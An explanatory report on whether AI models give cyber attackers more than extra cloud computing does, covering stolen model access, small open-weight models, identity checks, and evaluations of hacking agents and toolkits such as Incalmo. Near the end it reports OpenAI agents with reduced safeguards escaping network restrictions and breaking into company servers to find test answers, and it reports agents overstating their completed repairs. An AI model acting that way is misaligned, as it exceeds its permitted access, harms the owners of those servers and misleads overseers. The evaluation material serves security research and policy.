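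By 2026 the losses had passed that estimate. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) summarises Google's investigations of thefts from companies in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Some victims incurred over $100,000 in charges in a single day. In one case the thieves made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. Several victims had never switched on their cloud provider's model services, so the intruders switched them on.

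Attackers resell much of this access. One service offered customers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while passing almost $1 million in costs to a victim. At that price, it would take around 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover the bill. The trade has also become more specialised. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that some groups concentrate on breaking into accounts and others on selling the access, through gateways that pool many stolen keys. Techzine describes a campaign with a similar supply chain, in which criminals found, tested and sold access to other people's AI systems. Researchers' decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions from that campaign between December 2025 and January 2026.

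Cheap stolen access makes a model more profitable for an attacker. In the earlier example, the model cost $2 per target and stopped being worthwhile if its success rate fell to 0.3%. If it were almost free, the attacker would make nearly $50,000 instead of $29,900, and would gain from any success rate above the script's 0.1%. Bulk spam would still be difficult. Even at 500,000 calls every eight hours, writing a separate email to each of the 350 million addresses in Herley's spam campaign would take more than seven months, and the account's owner would probably notice the bill long before then.

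A thief with a stolen cloud account can often use either ordinary computing or models, so LLMjacking, the theft of model access, allows an unusually direct comparison of the two. Thieves used to mine cryptocurrency, but Google expects them to prioritize LLMjacking from now on. This suggests that they value model access more than computing power alone. But part of that value comes from selling the access to other people, many of whom want a chatbot, so the switch is weak evidence of how much a model helps someone break into a network.

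*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Bitsight found criminal forums selling an autonomous hacking tool that ran on stolen API keys. Discussion of AI agents on those forums had risen by 67%. The tool is stronger evidence of a link between stolen keys and attacks than the discussion is, but neither shows how many attacks succeeded. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, warned of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks" if companies fail to protect their accounts.

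Many people get models through unofficial routes without stealing an account. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that let other programs call the free versions of 64 model services. About 93% of the projects began in 2026, and users had bookmarked the most popular one nearly 76,000 times. Of the 62 services with published terms, 58 prohibit at least one of the practices involved.

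This is a large supply of free model use, and attackers can draw on it like anyone else. But the users aren't necessarily attackers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) traces part of the demand for unofficial access to researchers in places such as China, where American developers do not offer their best models. It also documents sellers who misrepresent which model they provide. An attacker who pays such a seller for a leading model may get a weaker one, in which case tests of the leading model would overstate what the attacker gained.

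### Models on the attacker's own machines

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model does not need an account at all, and smaller models run on ordinary hardware.

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, used test results for more than 5,000 open models to measure how large a model had to be to average 35% across six tests of reasoning, mathematics and other skills. The required size fell about tenfold in a year. Puri warns that developers may tune their models to do well on such tests, so the improvement in useful ability could be smaller than the results suggest.

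Puri then estimated how much computing an attacker would need for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images. The estimates started from real campaigns, including automated disinformation around the Brexit referendum and an email scam that cost companies millions of dollars. Puri broke each campaign down into pieces of text, images and audio, and measured the work needed to generate each kind on a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. Puri used simulations to account for uncertain details, such as message length or model size.

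Most of the campaigns could have run on a single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop computer. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more computing power than the upper estimate for any campaign. So computing power would not have limited these attackers, even without a cloud account.

However, the estimates cover only the production of material, not whether the phishing emails would fool anyone or the voice clones would bring in money. Puri assumed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a trained model, and acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this size are good enough for all these campaigns. In these attacks, the attacker can also generate each item more or less separately. An agent breaking into a company, by contrast, has to keep track of what it has tried and recover from its mistakes over many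 steps, so a small model that writes good emails may still be bad at breaking into systems.

Even so, Puri's figures on botnets pose a problem for the cloud argument. By the rough estimate above, Smominru did as much arithmetic as about thirty H100s, far more than most of these campaigns would need. If its machines had enough memory, many could each have run a small model, avoiding the slow connections between them. Its operators mined cryptocurrency instead, because models of this kind did not exist until years later.

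### Identity checks and monitoring

Governments and companies can try to stop attackers when they rent machines or when they use a model. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule on renting machines. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The bureau noted that companies in other industries use similar checks to detect fraud and the financing of terrorism.

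The proposal appears to have stalled. Public comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no later steps. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a March 2025 copy of the proposal, describes it as "not yet enacted".

Cloud companies opposed the idea, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told the department that identity checks were costly and did little to reduce abuse at scale. The Chamber speaks for businesses that would have to pay for the checks, but the spread of LLMjacking supports part of its objection. When a thief uses a stolen account, the cloud company has already verified the account's real owner. Checks would work better against attackers who now rent machines under false names.

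A different US rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Until then, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, export controls did not stop data centres abroad from giving Chinese companies remote use of chips that those companies could not have imported without a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 750 H100s. The rule might slow a company training a large model, but a fraudster who needs ten old V100s is far below the threshold.

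If such a threshold were low enough to catch fraudsters, it would also catch much legitimate work. Puri measured the computing needed for several ordinary uses of AI, including predicting protein structures and transcribing customer service calls, and each needed more than any of the attack campaigns.

Monitoring by model providers can reveal something about what a customer is trying to do, which identity checks cannot. A company that rents out plain machines can see how heavily a customer uses them but often has little idea why. A model's user has to describe at least part of the task in words, which the provider can check for signs of an attack. Providers do act on what they find. OpenAI, for example, has closed accounts that attackers were using.

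Stolen and resold access weakens this kind of monitoring. A gateway that mixes requests from hundreds of customers makes it harder to trace a suspicious request to a person. In 2024, the default logs for Amazon's Bedrock model service left out the text of prompts and replies, so victims could not see what intruders had asked for. Some criminals checked whether stolen accounts had full logging turned on and avoided those that did. Amazon initially let the leaked Permiso key keep calling models after detecting the leak, but later added Bedrock to the services it restricts when it detects a leaked key.

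| How the attacker gets the model | Would identity checks on cloud customers help? | Can anyone monitor the prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Own account with a model provider | Only if the provider makes similar checks | Yes, the provider |
| Stolen cloud account | Little, because the account belongs to a real customer | Partly, depending on the service and its logs |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | Yes, if the checks cover the attacker | Usually not |
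| Open-weight model at home | No | No |

Identity checks may matter more for the largest open-weight models, because these need several specialised chips and most attackers would have to rent machines to run them. But neither control applies to models small enough to run on a home computer. Puri expects account closures to push more attackers towards these models. Providers' records of misuse would then miss a growing share of attackers, and a fall in reported cases could simply mean that attackers had switched to models they run themselves.

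## Tests of models against existing automated tools

A direct way to test whether models help attackers more than cloud computing does is to give a model and a conventional program the same targets. If a free vulnerability scanner breaks in as often as the model does, an attacker might do just as well by renting more machines and running more scanners. Few researchers have included a scanner in their tests. The best-known comparisons come from a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, which tested GPT-4 in 2024. Others have since tested far stronger models, but they have mostly compared the models with one another or used the time a person would need as the benchmark.

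### GPT-4 on practice websites

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) ran the earliest of these tests, in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*. They gave a GPT-4 agent practice websites with 15 different weaknesses. The agent could use a web browser, run commands, write Python code and read six public documents about web hacking. The researchers told it to hack each website but didn't tell it what the weakness was. It had five attempts per website, each lasting up to ten minutes. GPT-4 succeeded at least once on 11 of the 15 weaknesses (73%), and in 43% of all attempts. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, succeeded on one, and eight open-weight models succeeded on none.

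In one of these attacks, the agent had to work out how a database was organised from a website that returned almost no feedback. It sometimes gave up on one kind of attack and tried another, and a single success could take 48 actions. But its success rate fell to 13% without the documents and the detailed prompt. It also did much worse outside the laboratory. In a test on about 50 real websites that looked old and poorly maintained, it found one weakness, on a site that held no personal information.

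The study did not compare the agent with a scanner, and the security researcher Chris Rohlf objected to this in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024). Conventional tools such as sqlmap and Burp already find and exploit the same kinds of weakness by trying many variations, and testers had automated even the database attack more than 15 years earlier. Rohlf thought the agent had perhaps needed slightly fewer tries than such a tool would, but this saves an attacker very little because each try costs almost nothing. The cloud argument is strong for these targets, since more machines running free software could probably have done much of the same work.

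### Fifteen published flaws

Two months later the group tested agents on flaws in real software, and this time it included scanners. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) covers 15 flaws that were already public, mostly in website software. Attackers value such one-day vulnerabilities because many organisations are slow to install fixes. The researchers gave a GPT-4 agent the public description of each flaw, along with a browser, a command line and web search. The agent was only 91 lines of code. They also tested nine other models and ran ZAP and Metasploit, two free tools that professional testers use.

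GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts and succeeded in 40% of single attempts. The nine other models and the two scanners exploited none.

The comparison overstates GPT-4's advantage over the scanners. The researchers could not run ZAP or Metasploit on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages. They also gave GPT-4 descriptions of the flaws, which a scanner that works by fixed rules cannot use, although a person could have used them to choose a ready-made attack from Metasploit. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 had the same information as the scanners. It then identified the right flaw in five of 15 cases but exploited only one, while the scanners exploited none.

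The results show how a model can make parallel computing more useful. Going from one attempt to five raised GPT-4's success from 40% to 87% because, unlike a scanner with fixed rules, it did not do the same thing every time. Extra attempts were also fairly cheap, at an average of $3.52 each, or $8.80 per success. The researchers guessed that a human expert would need half an hour per flaw and cost $25.

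### Rohlf's objection and a later test

Rohlf thought the agent might have achieved much of the 87% by searching the web for public attack code and running it. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), he reported finding such code for 11 of the flaws. Most of it was only a few lines long, and the official US database of flaws linked to it. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed to exploit the flaw because the description left out a detail that the public code contained. He could not check what the agent had done because the researchers had kept their prompts, code and outputs private.

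In April 2024, he concluded that GPT-4 could serve as an "intelligent scanner and crawler", but that nobody had shown it could hack on its own, even when the attack took only a few lines. He warned against confusing "things AI can do with things we can only do with AI".

This objection counts strongly against the claim that GPT-4 could invent attacks, but less against the claim that it could help attackers, because somebody still has to find the public code, adapt it to the target and work out why it fails. The researchers estimated that using the agent would have saved an expert about half an hour and $16 per flaw. A novice who could not have done the work at all without it might have gained much more, but the study included no novices.

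In June 2024, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, including Fang and others from the earlier studies, published the nearest thing to a reply, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. They made sure that their agents did not look the flaws up online. They used 14 flaws in web software, all published after GPT-4's training data ended, and withheld the descriptions. One GPT-4 agent explored each website and sent in others that specialised in particular kinds of attack. Together, the agents exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts, about twice as many as a single GPT-4 agent. ZAP and Metasploit again exploited none.

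| Test of GPT-4 | Success within five attempts | Success per attempt | Scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 weaknesses in practice websites | 73% | 43% | Not tested |
| 15 published flaws, with descriptions | 87% | 40% | 0%, but several flaws did not suit them |
| The same 15 flaws, without descriptions | 7% | – | As above |
| 14 newer flaws, without descriptions, team of agents | 42% | 18% | 0% |

The last row is the fairest comparison with scanners, and it favours the model. ZAP found nothing by itself, but a team of GPT-4 agents, in which one specialist could run ZAP and another could run sqlmap, succeeded on about six of the 14 flaws. This suggests that GPT-4 contributed by deciding which page to attack, choosing a tool, looking at the result and trying something else. However, 14 flaws is a small sample, and the researchers gave the agents background reading. They also provided a user account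 on the website where an attack required one, which a real attacker would often have to get first.

### After GPT-4

GPT-4 is now a poor guide to what models can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model could complete the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

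The AI Security Institute also estimates how long each of its tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In February 2026, the institute estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by a wide margin. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more on every attempt, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and the institute timed real experts on only some of its tasks. But it limited how much text the models could read and write, which lowered their scores.

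Anthropic ran a close variant of the one-day study with much harder targets. It gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser, rather than descriptions of the flaws, and the model built working attacks from eight of them. Attackers have long studied fixes to work out what they repair, but the work is slow and specialised. Of 25 flaws that the security firm Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit. Anthropic concluded that a shortage of specialists no longer limits turning fixes into attacks much. An attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection.

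Cloud computing suits fuzzing, the automated search for inputs that crash a program, because thousands of copies of a fuzzer can run at once. But turning a crash into a working attack has usually taken a skilled person. *ExploitGym* tests whether AI agents can do this step. The agent gets an input that triggers a known flaw and must build a working attack from it. The benchmark contains 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and the core of the Linux operating system. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). Even a success rate of one in six is useful to an attacker whose fuzzers produce hundreds of crashes, whereas renting more machines would only have produced more crashes.

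### Taking over a whole network

Hutchins believes that a simple script could do most of the work that follows the first break-in. The AI Security Institute has tested whether models can do this work on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking full control of the network requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so it does not have to break in.

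In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 took over the network soon afterwards in 2 of 10 attempts, and the institute later reported 3 of 10. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also took over a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of systems that control industrial equipment.

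These models got further when they could use more computing. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. An attacker with an agent can therefore use extra computing to work longer on a single target, as well as to run more copies of the agent.

But The Last Ones is an imperfect test of Hutchins's belief because the institute's experts arranged its security weaknesses in a chain for the model to follow. Anyone who knew the chain could write an ordinary script that completed it every time, so the model's advantage was that it saved someone from writing the script.

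The institute's newest network, Zero Energy, removes most of this difficulty. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A script therefore had no planned route to follow. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

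| Network | Model | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
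| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take over the network, even with repeated attempts. It was the control in this experiment, so it presumably had the same hacking tools as the two newer models. If so, the tools were not enough on their own, or even with a somewhat weaker model running them. This is the best evidence so far that a model can add something that more copies of existing software do not.

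GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Fang and colleagues assumed that a human expert would cost $50 an hour. Thesis9 also notes that an error in the setup gave the model a head start, so the run might otherwise have taken longer or cost more. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advised on the institute's harder networks, responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

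### Flaws with no public answer

Rohlf's objection to the one-day study also applies to many later tests, because a published flaw often comes with published attack code and a published fix. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tried to avoid this problem by using flaws that were not public. They prepared five pieces of software, four containing flaws they had investigated themselves and a fifth that was a variant they had constructed. They had privately reported some of the flaws to the software's makers, who had not yet fixed them.

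An agent had three hours either to attack the software or to repair it. A repair had to stop the attack and leave the software working. The researchers wrote fixed programs to score the results from 0 to 1, with credit for partial success, so no language model judged another. These were the average scores of the seven systems they compared:

| Model | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
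| GLM-5.3 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, for security work | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.04 | 0.22 |

An attack score of 0.60 does not mean that a model exploited 60% of the flaws, and the attack and repair scores measure success differently. Even so, four of the seven models did well at attacking software for which they could not have looked up the answer. The researchers acknowledge that a model's training data could have included a solution unknown to them, but this seems unlikely for flaws that the software's makers had only just heard about. Copying public code may explain much of GPT-4's success in 2024, but it does not explain these scores well.

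The models scored higher on attack in three of the five software cases and higher on repair in the other two. In the case with the largest gap, they averaged 0.60 for attack and 0.08 for repair.

Heldt and colleagues also tested three older models on 209 publicly known flaws in how programs handle memory. The models received the same crash reports whether they were attacking or defending. GPT-5.5 attacked 201 flaws successfully and repaired 178, while Claude Opus 4.7 attacked 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex was the only one that repaired more (175) than it attacked (161). This doesn't show that it is the safest of the three to release, because it repaired three fewer flaws than GPT-5.5 and its repairs outnumbered its attacks only because it was worse at attacking.

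In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol played both attacker and defender over many rounds. The attacker could read the defender's changes to the software, and the defender could see the attacks. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender went first and changed the code, but it also won a round if the defender's repair broke the software. The researchers reviewed only five of these rounds closely, so nobody knows how many of the 115 wins came from getting around a working repair.

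The researchers also looked at 524 periods in which the original attack had stopped working. Another attack succeeded in 92 of them (18%), a result that is more modest and easier to interpret. Some of these periods occurred while the defender was still making the repair.

In one of the rounds the researchers reviewed, the defender's change stopped the original attack, but the attacker then read the change and a later attack got through. A defence that stops every copy of a script may therefore not stop an agent that can study the defence. Seeing exactly what the defender had changed gave the attacker an unusual advantage, though attackers of open-source software often have it too.

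The agents' reports on their own repairs were also unreliable. In nine of 12 sampled cases on the nonpublic software where an agent said it had completed a repair, the repair earned less than full marks. A defender who trusts such a report may not find out it is wrong until somebody breaks in, whereas an attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked.

### Defenders, operators and ordinary tools

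The AI Security Institute's test networks have had no security team trying to stop the model. The Last Ones also lacked defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended companies once it was inside their networks, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. Zero Energy had better security controls, but nobody was monitoring it either. RAND, an American research organisation, recommends in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that future tests include active defenders.

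Detection by defenders could shift the comparison between language models and cloud computing in either direction. In a laboratory, repeated attempts seem to carry little risk. At the 30% success rate that Mythos Preview first achieved, five attempts would give an attacker an 83% chance of at least one success, if the failures were independent. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the security team and spoil the other four. A conventional scanner might also alert the team, because it generates a lot of detectable activity and cannot reduce it on its own. No published result here measures whether a security team would catch the model or the scanner sooner.

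One piece of evidence comes from an unplanned incident outside the laboratory. Heldt and colleagues report that in July 2026, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards were looking for the answers to a test. The agents used previously unknown flaws to get around restrictions on their network access, and broke into servers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A single incident can't establish a success rate, but because these were working companies' systems, it is harder to dismiss the laboratory results as a product of easy targets.

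Another gap is that nearly all these tests measure what a model does alone, not how much it helps a person. An expert might correct the model's mistakes and get further than the model alone, while a novice might not know how to set it up or what to do with a network after gaining control of it. Only trials with human participants can measure either effect.

Most attackers also cannot use the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that the AI Security Institute tested, because the institute switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such work. An attacker would have to get around those safeguards or use an open-weight model. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in the institute's tests, and by July 2026 the institute had found that the gap had narrowed. With a gap of ten months, attackers could run something like GPT-6.2 Astra on their own machines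 by about the autumn of 2027. However, the institute warned that open-weight models might not repeat the sudden improvements that began with Mythos Preview.

Newer studies mostly don't compare models with scanners. Heldt and colleagues compared AI attackers with AI defenders, and the institute compared models with one another and with the hours a human would need. Running ZAP or Metasploit alone on Zero Energy would be easy but not very informative, because neither can select its own next step. A better comparison would be the kind of program Hutchins has in mind, which runs the same tools in an order that a skilled person has set in advance.

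Such a comparison would be close to how attackers now work. In November 2026, the NCSC said the tools AI agents were using in real attacks gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). If both sides of the comparison have the same tools, any advantage the model has must come from how it uses them.

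## Whether prompting and added software can replace skill

How a model uses its tools depends partly on the person directing it and the software around it. People often claim that a good prompt can make up for missing skill. Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* reports that criminals with "little more than basic computing knowledge" can now carry out some attacks, but adds that experts still stress precision, a sense of context and access to resources. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because people use "prompting" to mean several different things.

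### Wording, judgement and scaffolds

In the narrowest sense, prompting means wording a request well. The user states the goal, includes the relevant details and asks for the answer in a usable form. This takes practice but no knowledge of computer security.

Prompting can also include knowing what to ask for and how to check the answer. Someone who has broken into networks before will mention an odd delay in a server's replies because it might be a clue, and will notice if the model's plan relies on software the server doesn't run. A novice can copy an expert's phrasing but won't know which details matter.

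Building a scaffold takes programming ability because a scaffold contains code as well as written instructions, and building one for attacks takes security knowledge too. Some people also count this work as prompting because of the written instructions.

Wording a prompt takes no expertise, but judgement and building a scaffold (the software added around the model) do. If wording were enough, anyone with access to a good model could become a capable attacker almost immediately. Otherwise, novices have to get the judgement and the scaffold from the model itself or from an expert who has shared them.

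### What prompts and tools added to GPT-4

In March 2024 METR, a research group that tests AI models, measured how much it could improve GPT-4's performance without changing the model. The 195 tasks included writing programs, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. METR's simplest agent had a short prompt and could do little except run code.

This agent succeeded on 5% of the tasks using GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and on 30% using the June 2023 version, which had that training. METR then improved the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. It also used more computation on each step by having the model propose eight possible actions and a second model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, pick the best. Together, these changes raised the success rate to 38%.

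OpenAI's training added 26 percentage points (before rounding), about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's own work added only 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came with the model, and every customer got it without learning anything about prompting.

The comparison is rough. METR spent only a day or two on the prompt for the untrained GPT-4, so 5% is probably too low. It also tried a limited set of techniques, and only two of the 195 tasks concerned security. But Auto-GPT and another public scaffold did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent running the same model, so downloading a public scaffold may not make up for a lack of expertise.

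More recent measurements disagree about how much a scaffold matters. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with two commercial coding agents, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. It measured the length of the tasks a model could complete, judged by the time a person would need. Claude Code beat a simple loop in 50.7% of statistical resamples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%.

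*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found a much larger effect on general research questions that require browsing and reading files. On the harder questions, changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by up to 28 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this. However, the 28-point figure excludes runs that a software defect spoiled, and counting those runs as failures halves it. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, which may explain some of the gap. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 4 to 6 points between scaffolds.

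Scaffolds may affect cost more than success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that when different scaffolds ran the same model, their success rates stayed within 8 points, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. In the earlier worked example, the model cost $2 per target. A scaffold that used 40 times as many tokens would raise that to $80, more than the $30 that skilled labour cost.

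Extra computation can help agents more now than it did in 2024. METR's GPT-4 agents stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens on a task. The AI Security Institute has since found that larger budgets substantially improve performance on security tasks, and that newer models benefit more. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* adds that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an attack. On a set of medical tasks, where agents can't check their work, every model stopped improving within the standard budget.

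An agent that can test code helps novices, because checking answers is part of the judgement they lack. An attacker who can't tell whether code is correct can let the agent run it and see whether it gets in. But the target's response shows only whether the attack worked, not whether the defenders have noticed or whether the files on the machine are worth stealing.

### Incalmo

The clearest comparison of prompting and added software comes from tests of Incalmo, an attack toolkit that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built for language models. In the first results, which Anthropic summarised in June 2025, six models attacked ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. One network imitated that of the credit agency Equifax, from which attackers stole a large amount of personal data in 2017. With the toolkit, the models fully compromised five of the ten networks and partly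 compromised four. Without it, only one model succeeded at all, copying a single file from one network.

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 40 networks and compared the toolkit with a prompt written with the help of a security expert at a leading AI company. With that prompt and an ordinary command line, Claude Sonnet 4 reached at least one important machine or file on 3 of the 40 networks, in five attempts per network. With Incalmo, the same model did so on 37. In 2025, then, a prompt written with expert help could not replace the software.

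Singer and colleagues read through the logs to find out why. Depending on the model and the network, between 47% and 90% of the tasks the prompted models attempted were irrelevant to a successful attack. The models also got commands wrong on relevant tasks and lost track of their plans as the output of earlier commands piled up. One command returned more than 30,000 characters of file names.

Incalmo avoids these problems by dividing the work. The model never writes the detailed commands. It picks from five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or copying data out of it, and conventional programs carry them out:

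| Part | What it does | Who supplies the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | States which network to attack and what to look for | The user |
| Planner | Chooses the next task and reacts to the result | The language model |
| Task programs | Turn each task into exact commands | The toolkit's builders |
| Record of the network | Stores what the attack has found so far | The toolkit's builders |
| Route finder | Lists the machines that the attacker could reach next | The toolkit's builders |
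| Connection manager | Keeps control of machines already taken over | The toolkit's builders |

The researchers then removed parts of the toolkit to see which ones mattered. Without the five broad tasks, none of ten models succeeded on any of ten networks, even though they could still use 19 smaller ready-made actions. When the models kept the tasks but could no longer consult the record or the route finder, they succeeded on one to five fewer networks. In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the work of all the task programs as well as the planning, and failed on all three networks.

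The planner, by contrast, did not need to be a very capable model. Small, cheap models using Incalmo succeeded on nine of the ten networks, while larger models with the expert prompt succeeded on two. Successful attacks took less than an hour and cost at most $15.

A supporter of the cloud argument could reply that Incalmo is mostly an ordinary program with a language model attached. The researchers did test Caldera, a free attack tool that has a library of more than 1,000 actions and uses no language model. It made little progress on the ten networks and frequently attacked the machine it was running on. So neither the conventional tool nor the prompted models could do the job alone. But Caldera did not have Incalmo's task programs. A stricter test would run those programs under a fixed rule, such as attacking every machine the route finder lists. If that worked as well as the model did,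 Hutchins would be right that a script is enough.

The results also overstate the toolkit's value in some ways. Its creators built some of the tools for these scenarios, and Anthropic notes that an attacker would have to add new ones to threaten real networks. The test networks had no active defenders and contained only known flaws. The model was counted as successful on 37 networks because it reached at least one valuable item on each, but it collected everything of value on only nine. On the three networks where it failed, it didn't seem to take into account that scanning from inside a network can reveal machines that are invisible from outside. A human expert would have known this, but nobody had built it into the toolkit.

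Newer models supply more of the missing skill themselves. Anthropic later gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only a command line and standard security software. In two of five attempts on the Equifax network, it identified the vulnerable program, recalled the published flaw and wrote a working attack. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, responded that automatic exploitation "will be a major change in cybersecurity". But without the toolkit, Sonnet 4.5 still could not make meaningful progress on five of nine networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve takeovers of Zero Energy suggest that the best models now need such toolkits much less, although the networks are not directly comparable.

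### Experts, novices and agents in one contest

Incalmo's models worked alone, whereas *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied people using models during a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest at a university. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study, most of them undergraduates. They had an AI assistant that could use several Claude models, and the researchers analysed 2,299 messages from the 38 who used it. The 17 challenges were new, so nobody could find the answers online.

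Prompting skill made a large difference. Participants with more AI expertise succeeded at 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little. They also ran into fewer AI errors (17% compared with 42%). Contestants who knew security well gave the model information it otherwise lacked, such as their own theories, selected error messages and details of the system they were attacking. Novices tended to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. The lowest-scoring teams often repeated the request in the same conversation, hoping for a better answer.

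Very few contestants checked the model's commands before running them. Before the contest, most had said they would want to understand a command before running it. During the contest, half of the replies containing a command's output came within 23 seconds of the model suggesting the command, and contestants rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. Even those with high expertise usually ran commands straight away. Their advantage came mainly from what they told the model, and much less from reviewing its commands.

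Skill with AI partly made up for a lack of security knowledge. Among participants who knew little about security but a lot about using AI, 64% earned middling or high scores. Of those who knew little about either, 85% solved one challenge or none. One complete beginner solved several challenges by asking the assistant to explain things and using each explanation in the next request. This participant later said their greatest limitation was not knowing what to ask.

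These figures probably overstate how much prompt wording alone can help. The researchers measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people said they had already solved with AI, so people with high scores had practised both prompting and security. The groups were also small, and there was no comparison group without AI.

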